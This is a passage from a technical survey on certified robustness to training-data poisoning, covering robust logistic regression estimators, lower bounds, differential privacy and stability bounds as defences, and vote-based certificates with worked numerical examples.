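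The trimmed likelihood is not concave, so the algorithm may stop at a point that is not the global optimum. The main step of the proof shows that every stopping point is close to θ* anyway. Let Δ = θ* − θ̂, code the labels as 0 and 1, and let p* and p̂ be the true and fitted probabilities of a positive label. When the algorithm stops, the gradient has almost no component along Δ, so the sum of (y − p̂) Δ·x over the kept examples is close to zero. The sum has three parts:

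- **Signal from clean examples.** The terms (p* − p̂) Δ·x are never negative, because a larger θ·x always means a larger probability. Their average is at least a constant times ‖Δ‖².
- **Noise from clean examples.** The terms (y − p*) Δ·x average zero over the full clean sample. Some of the sample is missing, and not at random, but with thin tails no small share of the examples can carry much of the average. The loss changes it by at most about α log(1/α)‖Δ‖.
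- **Corrupted examples.** Every corrupted example that survives fits at least as well as the clean ones that the algorithm dropped, or the algorithm would have swapped them. This limits y − p̂. The features are genuine, which limits Δ·x, so this part is also at most about α log(1/α)‖Δ‖.

The sum can be near zero only if the signal does not exceed the other two parts, so ‖Δ‖² is at most a constant times α log(1/α)‖Δ‖. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ gives the theorem.

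With binary labels, y − p̂ lies between −1 and 1 whether or not the algorithm trims, so the proof also applies to ordinary logistic regression. A new calculation gives explicit numbers for this case. Like the analysis of RoLR, it assumes uncorrelated normal features of variance 1 and a θ* of length 1. It also assumes a maximum likelihood fit within the unit ball, with unlimited data. With labels coded ±1, flipping a label y adds exactly y θ·x to that example's loss, so flipping a share α of the labels adds a term linear in θ to the average loss. The slope of this term is largest when the attacker picks the examples with the most extreme features along one direction, and it is at most 0.029 for α = 1% and 0.117 for α = 5%.

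The curvature of the clean loss is at least 0.144 throughout the unit ball, so the estimate moves by at most the slope divided by 0.144. This bound is 0.20 when 1% of labels are flipped, 0.81 at 5%, and 1 at about 6.4%. Undefended logistic regression therefore has a guarantee against label flips, at a rate at least as good as the theorem's. Trimming matters more when the responses are counts out of m trials and m is large, because a single corrupted response can be wrong by up to m.

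### Filtering corrupted features

If the attacker also controls the features, the limit on Δ·x no longer holds. Trimming by likelihood does not restore it, because an outlier with extreme features can fit a wrong θ perfectly. Awasthi and colleagues therefore run a filter before the trimmed fit. They first rescale the features so that clean ones have variance 1 in every direction. The filter then removes or down-weights examples until the remaining data also have variance close to 1 in every direction.

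If a share α of the examples are outliers at distance t in one direction, they add about αt² to the variance in that direction. A filter that allows excess variance of order α log(1/α) therefore limits their distance to about √log(1/α), which is 2.1 standard deviations for α = 1%. RoLR's threshold for 20 features and 1,000 examples allows 12.6. With this filter, the rest of the proof still holds and the error is again of order α log(1/α), even against an attacker who sees the sample and replaces whole examples. Because binary labels already bound y − p̂, an ordinary logistic fit after filtering should achieve about the same rate.

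The filter works only if the analyst knows the covariance of the clean features. If 1% of the examples are outliers at distance 10 in some direction, they raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 2, which could also be the variance of a clean feature. The analyst could estimate the covariance from a large clean set of unlabelled examples, but the theorem does not cover an analyst who has only the poisoned data. If only the labels are corrupted, the analyst does not need to know the covariance, because the fit adapts to any linear rescaling of the features.

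SEVER, a method by Diakonikolas and colleagues, applies a similar filter to gradients. As Ioannou and colleagues describe it, it fits a model with any standard learner, removes examples whose gradients at the fitted parameters are outliers, and refits, repeating as needed. Its error is of order √α. Awasthi and colleagues also cite a near-linear-time method by Jambulapati and colleagues with the same error rate. Awasthi and colleagues say that the proof for this method, like that of Prasad and colleagues, assumes a lower bound on curvature that binomial models do not meet. This objection is too strong for Prasad and colleagues' robust gradient descent, because their corollary for logistic regression only needs the curvature to be positive on average, which a bounded parameter set ensures.

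For models with few relevant features, *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* uses a faster step. It trims the largest and smallest values of each gradient coordinate separately, then keeps only the largest weights. Each step takes little longer than a step of ordinary gradient descent, but the outlier term in the error bound includes a factor of √s, where s is the number of features with non-zero weights.

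### Why some error of order α is unavoidable

No estimator can achieve an error below order α, even with unlimited data, because an attacker can make two different models produce the same training data. For normal features with variance 1, the argument gives an explicit constant for this lower bound.

If two parameter vectors are a distance D apart, their models' probabilities for an example x differ by at most a quarter of the difference between their values of θ·x, because the slope of the logistic function is at most ¼. Averaged over x, the gap between the probabilities is at most 0.2D. Whichever model is true, the attacker can flip labels so that the labels follow the midpoint of the two probabilities. This requires flipping at most about 0.1D of the labels, so an attacker who can corrupt a share α of the examples can do it for D = 10α.

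The poisoned data then have the same distribution under both models, so no learner can determine which one is true. Any estimate is at least 5α away from one of them. For α = 1%, the unavoidable error is at least 0.05, while the bound above for the ordinary fit under label flips is 0.20. Awasthi and colleagues credit Chao Gao with a general lower bound of order α, so their rate is optimal up to a logarithm. The √α rate of robust gradient descent is further from the limit, but that method allows heavier tails and does not require the covariance to be known.

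### Theory from 2025 and 2026

*Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (Das, Chatterjee and Batra, 2026) studies models in which a numerical response equals f(θ*·x) plus noise, for a known function f. Its algorithm multiplies each feature vector by its response, robustly finds the direction in which these products have the largest average square, and starts robust gradient descent from that direction. When the features are normal and the attacker can replace examples after seeing them, the final error is of order √α, and the running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data set.

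Das and colleagues list the logistic function among their applications, but their theorem applies to numerical responses whose mean follows a logistic curve, not to logistic regression with binary labels. They assume noise of constant variance, whereas the variance of a binary label is p(1 − p), which changes with x. This difference makes the algorithm's first stage fail. With labels coded ±1, multiplying x by y changes only its sign, so the products have the same average square in every direction and the first stage cannot locate θ*. The mean of the products points towards θ*, but this stage does not use it. Coding the labels as 0 and 1 does not help, because the average square is still the same in every direction.

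Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, study halfspaces, the linear classifiers that predict the sign of θ·x plus a constant. They assume that the features are independent fair coin flips with values ±1. Their algorithm takes polynomial time, while earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees took time exponential in the desired accuracy. Its classification error is at most α raised to a constant power, plus a margin γ that the user chooses. For label noise, they give a power of 1/25, which they say may be possible to improve. At α = 1%, α^(1/25) is 0.83, which is worse than guessing, and a bound below 10% would require α to be less than 10⁻²⁵. The paper also contains a theorem on logistic regression itself, but it assumes clean data.

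*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, September 2026) reduced the classification error to α + γ. The usual approach, which picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the poisoned data, guarantees only 2α + γ, because that classifier may misclassify a share α of the remaining clean examples and all of the clean examples the attacker removed.

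A deterministic classifier cannot achieve error below 2α in general. Suppose that one input makes up a share 2α of the data and the attacker reverses the label on half of its occurrences, so that the learner can no longer tell which label is right. A fixed guess may be wrong every time the input occurs, for an error of 2α, while a coin flip is wrong half the time, for an error of α. Earlier in 2026, Blanc showed that randomised classifiers can reach α + γ in general, but he did not give an efficient algorithm. For each candidate classifier, his method computes how much poisoning would be needed to explain the data if that candidate were true, and allows the randomised classifier only that much error relative to the candidate. Klivans and colleagues find such a randomised classifier by solving a sequence of simpler optimisation problems.

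For halfspaces with normal features, their running time is d raised to a power of about 1/γ², ignoring logarithms. At γ = 0.1 the exponent is of order 100, so the result is theoretical. The learner also needs unlabelled examples from the clean distribution. Like the halfspace result of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the theorem bounds classification error, not parameter error. It also assumes that clean labels are a fixed function of the features. In a logistic model with θ* of length 1, a third of clean labels disagree with the sign of θ*·x, and these would have to count as poisoned.

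### The rates compared

The table omits the constants and the sampling error. At d = 20 and α = 1%, √(α log d) is 0.17, so a constant of 6 would push the bound above 1, the error of the zero vector. A constant of 22 would do the same for α log(1/α). Until someone works out the constants, most of these rates cannot serve as numerical certificates. The entries for SEVER and Jambulapati et al. follow the descriptions by Das et al. and Awasthi et al.

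| Method | What the attacker may do | Main assumptions | Rate in α | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust gradient descent (Prasad and colleagues) | Add examples without seeing the sample | Bounded eighth moments, bounded θ | √(α log d) | About d³ per robust mean |
| Trimmed likelihood (Awasthi and colleagues) | Replace labels | Thin-tailed features, bounded θ | α log(1/α) | Up to order 1/α² refits |
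| Filter, then trimmed likelihood (Awasthi and colleagues) | Replace examples | The same, plus known covariance | α log(1/α) | The same, plus a near-linear filter |
| Trimmed gradients (*High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation*) | Replace examples | Thin-tailed features, s non-zero weights | α√s log(nd) | Near-linear per step |
| SEVER | Replace examples | Conditions on the clean gradients | √α | Polynomial |
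| Jambulapati and colleagues | Replace examples | Moment conditions, curvature limits | √α | Near-linear |
| Single-index recovery (Das and colleagues) | Replace examples | Normal features, constant noise variance; excludes binary labels | √α | Near-linear |
| Halfspaces with ±1 features (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | Replace examples | Uniform features, clean labels fixed by a halfspace | A constant power of α, classification error only | Polynomial |
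| Randomised classifiers (Klivans and colleagues) | Replace examples | Known feature distribution, clean labels fixed by the features | α, classification error only | d to a power of about 1/γ² for halfspaces |

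## Error bounds that follow from differential privacy

A differentially private learner has a poisoning guarantee with explicit constants and no assumptions about the clean data, which most of the robust estimators above lack. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. With ε = 0.1, for instance, it covers only a few dozen, however large the training set is. Regularised logistic regression without noise also has an explicit guarantee, and output perturbation scales its noise to that guarantee.

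### One changed example

Ma and colleagues start with two training sets, D and D̃, that differ in one example. J is again the attacker's expected cost, which is low when the attack succeeds. Suppose first that the cost C is never negative. For an ε-differentially private learner, their lemma states that

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−ε) J(D).

To prove it, take any number a ≥ 0 and consider the parameter vectors whose cost exceeds a. Privacy limits how much the probability of this set can differ between the two training sets:

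P(C(M(D)) > a) ≤ e^ε · P(C(M(D̃)) > a).

The expected value of a non-negative random variable is the integral, over all a ≥ 0, of the probability that the variable exceeds a. Integrating both sides over a therefore gives the lemma, J(D) ≤ e^ε J(D̃).

Other attackers try to maximize a quantity, such as the loss on a set of test items. Ma and colleagues define the cost C for these attackers as minus the loss, so it is never positive. The same argument, applied to −C with D and D̃ exchanged, gives J(D̃) ≥ e^ε J(D). One changed example can therefore multiply the expected loss by at most e^ε, even though the logistic loss has no upper limit.

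### k changed examples

Applying the lemma k times, as in group privacy, gives the main theorem:

- J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) J(D) if C is never negative.
- J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) J(D) if C is never positive.

Suppose that a private learner with ε = 0.1 has an expected error of 5% when it trains on clean data. If the attacker's cost is minus the error, the theorem limits the poisoned error to 5% × e^(0.1k). Using the accuracy as the cost gives the attacker the same goal. The accuracy is never negative and starts at 95%, so the theorem then keeps it at or above 95% × e^(−0.1k), which is a different limit on the error.

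| Changed examples k | Limit on the error, from the error | Limit on the error, from the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 65.1% |
| 20 | 36.9% | 87.1% |
| 23 | 49.9% | 90.5% |
| 30 | none (above 100%) | 95.3% |

The first bound is tighter up to k = 29. At k = 30, the first bound guarantees nothing, and the second, though it never reaches 100%, allows an error rate far worse than guessing.

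Ma and colleagues also turn the theorem round to give the number of changes an attack requires. To divide a non-negative cost by τ, or to multiply a non-positive one by τ, the attacker has to change at least

k ≥ (1/ε) log τ

examples, where log is the natural logarithm. Raising the error from 5% to 50% means τ = 10, which takes at least 24 changes at ε = 0.1. Halving a non-negative cost takes at least 7.

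An attacker can make a differentially private learner's error grow as fast as the exponential bound allows. An artificial example is a learner that counts the training examples with a certain mark and ignores everything else. With j marked examples, it has probability 5% × e^(0.1j) of outputting a classifier that is always wrong, and otherwise it outputs a perfect classifier. Beyond j = 23 the probability stays constant. This learner is 0.1-differentially private, and an attacker who inserts k marked examples reaches the bound exactly for every k up to 23. A better certificate therefore has to use some property of the learner besides privacy.

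In logistic regression, output perturbation adds zero-mean noise b to the fitted parameters. If the attacker's cost is half the squared distance to a target, the noise alone contributes half the average of ‖b‖² to the expected cost J. No attack can remove this contribution, yet the theorem's lower bound falls towards zero as the number of poisoned examples k grows. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks did not reach the bound, and they suggest that a proof tailored to the learner might give a tighter one.

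A defender usually has only the poisoned data and can't compute J(D), but the theorem also bounds J(D) in terms of the expected error after poisoning. Suppose a private learner with ε = 0.1, trained on the poisoned data, has an expected error of 20% on trusted test items, and the attacker changed at most 10 training examples. Training on the clean data would then have given an expected error of at least 20% × e^(−1) ≈ 7.4%, so poisoning cannot have caused all of the error.

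The bound also depends on how neighbouring training sets are defined. Ma and colleagues count an altered example as one change. If only additions and deletions count as changes, altering an example takes two, and the exponent doubles. Ten altered examples could then raise the 5% error to 36.9% instead of 13.6%.

### The effect of the slack δ

Many private learners satisfy only the weaker (ε, δ) form. The theorem then needs a limit C̄ on the size of the cost, because an event of probability δ could otherwise have an unlimited effect on the average. For a non-negative cost, each step gives

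J(D̃) ≥ e^(−ε) (J(D) − C̄δ).

Ma and colleagues define what amounts to a constant s = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1). Adding s to both sides shows that J + s shrinks by a factor of at most e^ε per step, so after k steps

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) (J(D) + s) − s.

This bound eventually reaches zero, whereas the bound for δ = 0 never does. With a clean cost of 0.5, C̄ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the bound is 0.184 at k = 10, 0.0033 at k = 50 and zero from k = 86 onward, where the theorem no longer rules out complete success for the attacker. The difference is small in this example, because the bound for δ = 0 is only 0.00009 at k = 86. With δ = 0.001, the bound reaches zero at k = 40, where the bound for δ = 0 is still 0.009.

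For a non-positive cost, the bound is J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) (J(D) − s) + s. The theorem has the correct sign in the exponent, but the last lines of the published proof have e^(−kε), which would mean that poisoning always reduces the learner's error. In the example with 5% clean error, δ = 0.00001 raises the limit at k = 20 from 36.9% to 37.0%.

### From a number of examples to a fraction

Since k = αn, the exponent kε equals αnε. The theorem therefore gives only a weak bound when a constant fraction of a large data set is poisoned, unless ε is very small. The table again uses the standard that an expected error of 5% on clean data must stay below 50% after poisoning.

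| Training examples n | Largest certified α at ε = 0.1 | ε needed to certify α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.23% | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 0.023% | 0.0023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0023% | 0.00023 |

More generally, αnε has to stay near 1, so certifying a fraction α requires ε to be about 1/(αn). The last column also assumes that the clean error remains 5% at the smaller ε. More data makes this easier at a fixed ε, because each example has less influence and less noise is needed. But for a fixed α, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/n, which cancels that benefit, so certifying 1% of a million examples requires as much noise as certifying 1% of a thousand.

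Kamath puts the fraction of corrupted data that private algorithms tolerate at about 1/(εn), whereas contamination-robust estimators typically tolerate a constant fraction. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) also note in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* that research on private estimation mostly concerns settings where 1/ε is much smaller than n, so the resulting estimators do not withstand a constant fraction of corruption.

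### Learners that rarely fail

Ma and colleagues' theorem bounds an average cost on a particular data set. A user may instead want the kind of guarantee that robust estimators have, that the estimate is close to the true parameters with high probability. Asi and colleagues prove such a guarantee, which they call folklore and trace to Dwork and Lei (2009).

Suppose that an ε-differentially private learner has an error above some level with probability at most β on clean data. This probability covers both the random choice of the clean sample and the learner's noise. Then, for any γ between 0 and 1, after

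k = log(1/γ)/ε

changes, the error exceeds the same level with probability at most β/γ. The proof takes the set of all parameter vectors with too large an error and applies group privacy to it. The probability of this set grows by a factor of at most e^(kε) = 1/γ. The permitted error itself stays the same, and only the probability of exceeding it grows.

For example, let β = 0.000001, γ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.1. Then log(1/γ) ≈ 9.21, so the attacker can change up to 92 examples and the failure probability is still at most 1%.

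Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, prove a version that also covers δ > 0. They show that after k changes the failure probability is at most

e^(kε) (β + kδ).

The slack matters far more here than it did for an average cost, because the starting probability β is so small. In the example with 92 changes, δ = 10⁻⁵ raises the limit on the failure probability from 1% to 95%, even with the exact sum of the slack over 92 steps instead of the simpler expression above. For the slack to add at most about 0.01 percentage points, δ would have to be around 10⁻⁹.

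Georgiev and Hopkins state a stronger theorem than their proof supports. The theorem bounds the failure probability by a constant power of β, with no separate term for δ. A counterexample is a learner that outputs a bad vector with probability δ when its data contain one marked example, and never otherwise. It never fails on clean data, so β can be arbitrarily small, but changing one example to the marked one raises the failure probability to δ. The intermediate formula above is correct, and the theorem holds as stated when δ = 0.

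### Why a constant fraction needs a tiny failure probability

If the attacker controls a constant fraction α, group privacy multiplies the failure probability by e^(αnε). To keep the result below 1%, the learner needs

β ≤ 0.01 × e^(−αnε).

With α = 1% and ε = 0.1, the clean failure probability has to shrink exponentially with the number of examples n, from below 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ at n = 10,000 to below 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ at n = 100,000.

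The usual way to make a randomised algorithm more reliable is to run it several times and combine the results, but Georgiev and Hopkins warn that this weakens the privacy guarantee. If m runs reduce the failure probability to e^(−cm) for some constant c, they also raise the privacy parameter to mε. After k changes, the failure probability is at most e^(−m(c − kε)), which is useful only if k is less than c/ε. More runs lower the bound for such k, but they don't raise the c/ε threshold. They also cannot correct for an unrepresentative clean sample, since all runs use the same data.

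Some private algorithms reach such small failure probabilities in other ways. For estimating the mean of a normal distribution, Georgiev and Hopkins cite an algorithm that needs about log(1/β)/(ε × error) examples, among other terms. With log(1/β) = αnε, this term permits an error of order α, which is the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee under contamination. A private algorithm can therefore be as robust as the best robust estimator, up to constants, if its failure probability is small enough. But this algorithm takes exponential time, and Georgiev and Hopkins do not give a corresponding result for logistic regression.

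### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

Asi and colleagues also prove a theorem in the opposite direction, which turns a deterministic robust estimator into a private learner. For every possible output θ, they count the fewest training examples that would have to change for the estimator to return a vector close to θ. The private learner then draws θ with probability density proportional to e^(−ε × count/2). Outputs near the original estimate have a count near zero and are the most likely. Changing one training example alters each count by at most 1, so the learner is ε-differentially private.

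The private learner's error is at most four times that of the robust estimator, except with probability 2β, if the robust estimator tolerates

(2/ε) (d log(R/a + 1) + log(1/β))

changed examples. R limits the length of the estimate, and a is a chosen precision no larger than the robust estimator's error. Kamath notes that it is unclear in general how to compute the counts at all, although Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for some estimators.

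This construction links the estimators of the previous section to the privacy bounds, but it does not make them more robust. With 20 features, R = 1, a = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of at most 1% after k changes, the two theorems together require the original estimator to tolerate about 1,324 + 2k changes for the private one to have a guarantee against k, or about 1,524 for k = 100. Asi and colleagues show that private and robust estimation are essentially equivalent when the number of features is a small constant, but because of the factor d in the formula, the original estimator must tolerate many more changes in higher dimensions.

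### The same protection without noise

Regularised logistic regression has a poisoning guarantee of its own. Assume that every feature vector has length at most 1, including any constant feature for the intercept, and that the attacker replaces k of the n examples. Let θ̂ be the fit to the clean data and θ̃ the fit to the poisoned data. The following derivation uses the condition that the gradient is zero at each fit, which Ma and colleagues also use to construct their attacks:

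1. At θ̃, the gradient of the poisoned objective is zero. The clean objective differs from it in only k examples.
2. Each example's gradient has length at most 1, because it is the feature vector times a probability. Replacing one example therefore changes the average gradient by at most 2/n, and the clean objective's gradient at θ̃ has length at most 2k/n.
3. The penalty (Λ/2)‖θ‖² gives the clean objective a curvature of at least Λ in every direction. Its gradient is zero at θ̂, so at θ̃ it has length at least Λ‖θ̃ − θ̂‖.

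Together, the last two steps give

‖θ̃ − θ̂‖ ≤ 2k/(nΛ) = 2α/Λ.

This bound depends on the fraction of examples that are poisoned, not the number, so it does not weaken as the data set grows. It requires no assumption about where the clean data came from, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the learner. With Λ = 0.1, the fit moves by at most 0.2 when α = 1% and at most 1 when α = 5%.

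The protection comes from the limit on the features and from the penalty, and both have drawbacks. The setting used for RoLR has 20 uncorrelated normal features of variance 1 and a true parameter vector of length 1. Dividing all features by 6.7 brings 99.9% of the feature vectors within length 1, and the learner can shorten the rest, but this rescaling also increases the length of the true parameter vector to 6.7. With Λ = 0.001 the clean fit has a length of about 5.3, but with Λ = 0.1 the penalty shrinks it to at most 0.31. The bound does not include this shrinkage because it measures the distance from the clean fit, not from the true parameters.

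A new calculation shows how much poisoning the bound covers in this setting. At the clean fit θ̂, Λ‖θ̂‖ equals the length of the examples' average gradient. This length is greatest at θ = 0, where it is 0.413/(2 × 6.7) ≈ 0.031. So for any Λ, the bound 2α/Λ reaches ‖θ̂‖ at α = 1.5% or earlier. Above the α where this happens, the bound no longer rules out a fit of zero. With Λ = 0.001, that α is about 0.3%.

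These fractions are of the same order as 0.6%, the fraction at which RoLR's corrected guarantee for a million examples stops being better than the zero vector, although the two guarantees measure distance from different vectors. The limit here also shrinks as 1/√d, because typical feature vectors have length √d before rescaling. Kamath similarly observes that the mean of clipped data, in which vectors longer than a set length are shortened, is itself a robust estimator but has error of order α√d under contamination.

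### How output perturbation uses this bound

By the bound with k = 1, replacing one example moves the fit by at most Δ = 2/(nΛ). Output perturbation adds a random vector b with probability density proportional to e^(−ε‖b‖/Δ). A given output θ requires noise θ − θ̂ if the training data is clean and θ − θ̃ if it is poisoned. The lengths of these two vectors differ by at most Δ, so their densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which makes the learner ε-differentially private.

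After k changes to the training data, the noise vectors that produce a given output differ in length by at most kΔ, so their densities differ by a factor of at most e^(kε). For output perturbation, the exponent kε in this group privacy bound is the stability bound 2k/(nΛ) divided by the noise scale Δ/ε.

Adding noise does not make the fit move less. The noise has mean zero and the same distribution for both training sets, so the average output still moves by exactly θ̃ − θ̂. With objective perturbation, the random linear term is the same in the clean and poisoned objectives for any given draw of the noise, so it cancels in the derivation above and the minimiser still moves by at most 2α/Λ.

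The noise also increases the distance that a certificate has to allow. On clean data, the private output lies more than a distance t from the clean fit θ̂ with probability at least e^(−tε/Δ). Group privacy bounds the probability on poisoned data by e^(kε) times the clean probability, and this bound is below 1 only if t is greater than kΔ, which is 2α/Λ. The poisoned fit always lies within this distance if no noise is added. Noise makes the typical distance larger, because the average length of b is dΔ/ε, which is 20 times kΔ for 20 features and kε = 1.

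### An example with and without noise

A model with one feature shows how the two kinds of guarantee compare. It is trained on 1,000 examples, each with x = 1 or x = −1, and the label has the same sign as the feature in 770 of them. With no intercept and Λ = 0.1, the fitted slope is 0.8. A slope with the wrong sign would misclassify all 770.

The stability bound implies that replacing one example moves the slope by at most 2/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.02. The slope therefore keeps its sign for any k below 40. With output perturbation, the noise reverses the sign with probability ½e^(−40ε) even on clean data. The table gives upper limits on the probability of a wrong sign.

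| Replaced examples k | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 20 | 18.4% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 30 | 30.3% | 18.4% | 6.8% | 0% |
| 50 | 69.7% | 81.6% | 93.2% | 100% |

Up to k = 40, the entries with noise equal the bound from the theorem of Ma and colleagues, which is the clean probability times e^(kε). A smaller ε reduces e^(kε) but increases the clean probability. For k below 40 the second effect is larger, so stricter privacy makes the certificate worse, and the best certificate uses no noise.

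Noise helps only when the stability bound no longer guarantees the sign of the noise-free slope. At k = 50, the bound allows an attack that gives the noise-free slope the wrong sign every time, but with noise at ε = 0.1 the sign is still correct at least 18.4% of the time. These entries use the known shape of the noise, because the theorem alone would show only that the probability of a wrong sign is at most 99.3%. With noise, the guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the attack grows instead of disappearing suddenly, which matters most to a user who can't rule out a larger attack than expected.

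Both certificates are conservative here. To bring the slope to zero, an attacker has to replace 270 of the agreeing examples with disagreeing ones, which is 27% of the data rather than 4%. The stability bound counts only the penalty's curvature of 0.1, but the loss raises the average curvature to 0.34. The bound also allows each replacement to change the sum of the gradients by 2, but with one feature the change is at most 1. Each replacement therefore moves the slope by about 0.003 on average instead of 0.02. Output perturbation is conservative for the same reason, since it scales the noise to the same 0.02.

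A practical advantage of the privacy theorem over the stability bound is that it applies directly to every event and every cost function. The stability bound limits how far the parameters move, so a user who cares about another quantity has to work out how it depends on the parameters. For example, if a test input x has length at most 1, the bound guarantees that its predicted label stays the same only if |θ̂·x| exceeds 2α/Λ.

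*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* takes up the same question for neural networks.

That 2023 paper describes results in which private training gave some protection against particular poisoning attacks but little against inserted backdoors. It also reports Jagielski and Oprea's later claim that differential privacy alone cannot serve as a defence. Output-perturbed logistic regression is consistent with this claim when the attack is within the range of the stability bound, because there the protection comes from the bounded features and the penalty, and the noise only weakens the certificate.

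## Certificates computed for a particular dataset or prediction

The bounds so far hold for every possible data set, so they have to allow for data on which the learner is unusually easy to attack. A defender can instead compute a certificate for a particular data set and test input. The defender trains the model, measures how clearly it favours one label for that input, and calculates how many training examples an attacker would have to change to reverse the label. Such a certificate never covers a prediction that an attack within the budget could change, but it may fail to cover one that is safe.

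Most published experiments use neural networks. The calculations below are new and apply each method to the one-feature logistic regression from the previous section. That regression uses Λ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, 770 of which have a label that agrees with the feature, and its fitted slope is 0.8. An attacker has to replace 270 examples to bring the slope to zero, so a perfect certificate would cover 269 replacements.

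The defender's training data may already be poisoned. If the certificate covers at least as many changes as the attacker made, it also covers the clean training set, so training on that set would have given the same label.

### Votes among privately trained models

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, train many private models on the same data, each with fresh noise, and let them vote on each test input. The certificate covers the winner of the vote and not the output of any one model. From the vote counts they compute a lower confidence limit for the leading label's probability p and an upper limit for the runner-up's probability p₂. Group privacy then limits how far k changes can move the two probabilities. With δ = 0, the leader keeps at least e^(−kε)p and the runner-up gets at most e^(kε)p₂, so the leader stays ahead if

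k < log(p/p₂)/(2ε).

In the one-feature model, output perturbation with ε = 0.1 gives the slope the wrong sign with probability 0.92%. The condition becomes k < log(0.9908/0.0092)/0.2 ≈ 23.4, which certifies robustness to up to 23 changes.

With only two labels, a simpler argument certifies a larger k. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the prediction stays the same as long as the other label's probability is below one half. That requires e^(0.1k) × 0.92% < 50%, which holds up to k = 39. The general condition is stricter because it assumes that the leading label's probability falls as much as possible while the runner-up's rises as much as possible, and with two labels both can't happen at once. The two-label version is therefore the better choice for ordinary logistic regression.

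The stability bound also certified 39 changes, without any noise. With output perturbation, voting is no more robust than the noise-free fit, because the noise is symmetric around the fitted parameters and so the more likely label is always the one that the noise-free model predicts. Voting can improve robustness only if the learner adds its randomness in some other way, for example during training.

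The number of models also limits the certificate. At the 99.9% confidence level that Liu and colleagues use, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models shows only that the other label has a probability below 0.69%. At ε = 0.1, this certifies at most 42 changes, and certifying 84 would take about 61,000 models. With output perturbation, the defender fits the model once and redraws only the noise, so a million votes take little computation, whereas a method that adds noise during training has to train every model from scratch.

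### Tighter accounting for noisy gradient descent

Liu and colleagues train neural networks with noisy gradient descent. Each step draws a random batch, shortens every gradient to at most a fixed length, and adds normal noise to their sum. The privacy cost accumulates over thousands of steps, and (ε, δ) accounting overstates it. Rényi differential privacy instead limits an average of a power a of the ratio between the two output probabilities. If ε is its parameter at order a, then

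P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ (e^ε P(M(D̃) ∈ S))^((a−1)/a),

which has no additive slack.

A shortcut extends the formula for a single changed example to groups of k changed examples. If every example enters a batch with probability q, at least one of the k enters with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, and this value replaces q in the formula. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, a batch size of 128 gives q = 0.21%. With 127 changed examples, the probability that at least one enters a batch is 24%.

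The table gives the median and the largest number of certified changes over all test images. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. LeNet-5 is a small image network, and ResNet-18 is a larger one. The score version averages the models' class probabilities instead of counting their votes. Bagging trains each model on a random subsample of the data. Partition voting, a method by Levine and Feizi, splits the data into many disjoint parts and trains one model on each.

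| Data and network | Votes, Rényi | Scores, Rényi | Votes, (ε, δ) | Bagging | Partition voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 127 / 147 | 94 / 193 | 35 / 44 | 80 / 80 | 118 / 125 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 89 / 147 | 54 / 184 | 23 / 44 | 57 / 80 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3 / 13 | 3 / 17 | 0 / 2 | 4 / 8 | 4 / 7 |

By these figures, the new accounting raises the median certificate on MNIST from 35 to 127. These numbers count additions and deletions. Altering an image takes one deletion and one addition, so a certificate of 127 covers 63 altered images, or 0.1% of the training set.

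Liu and colleagues say that their method certifies more than twice as many poisoned examples as earlier ones. This is true of the largest certificates, such as 184 against 80 on Fashion-MNIST, but the score version that produces the 184 has a lower median certificate than bagging. The share of test images with both a correct label and a certificate for at least 80 changes is a better measure of the gain. On Fashion-MNIST, it is 52% for the voting version and at most 27% for the other methods. The method requires 1,000 networks for each of the first two data sets and 500 for CIFAR-10, each trained on 10,000 images.

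The group shortcut is also flawed because its proof assumes that k changed examples together move the sum of the gradients by no more than one clipped gradient can. If several of them are in the same batch, their gradients can point the same way and add up. For example, when q = 1, every batch contains all the data and the formula 1 − (1 − q)^k equals 1 for every k. This implies that changing a thousand examples weakens the privacy guarantee no more than changing one. In fact, k changes can move the sum k times as far as one change, and with Gaussian noise the Rényi divergence then grows with k².

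The error is smaller in the experiments because few batches contain more than one changed example. With 127 added images on MNIST, about 3% of batches do. At the noise level used in the MNIST comparison (a standard deviation of three times the clipping norm), the true worst-case privacy loss of a step at order a = 2 is about a third higher than the formula gives, and the gap widens at higher orders. Correct Rényi certificates would therefore be smaller than those in the table, and their narrow lead over partition voting on MNIST may disappear.

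### Malicious users in federated learning

In federated learning, many users train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the privacy argument to this setting. The server limits the length of each user's update and adds noise to the sum, so the guarantee covers everything a user contributes. Here k is the number of malicious users, who may corrupt their data and updates in any way. In a second version of the analysis, k is the number of poisoned examples.

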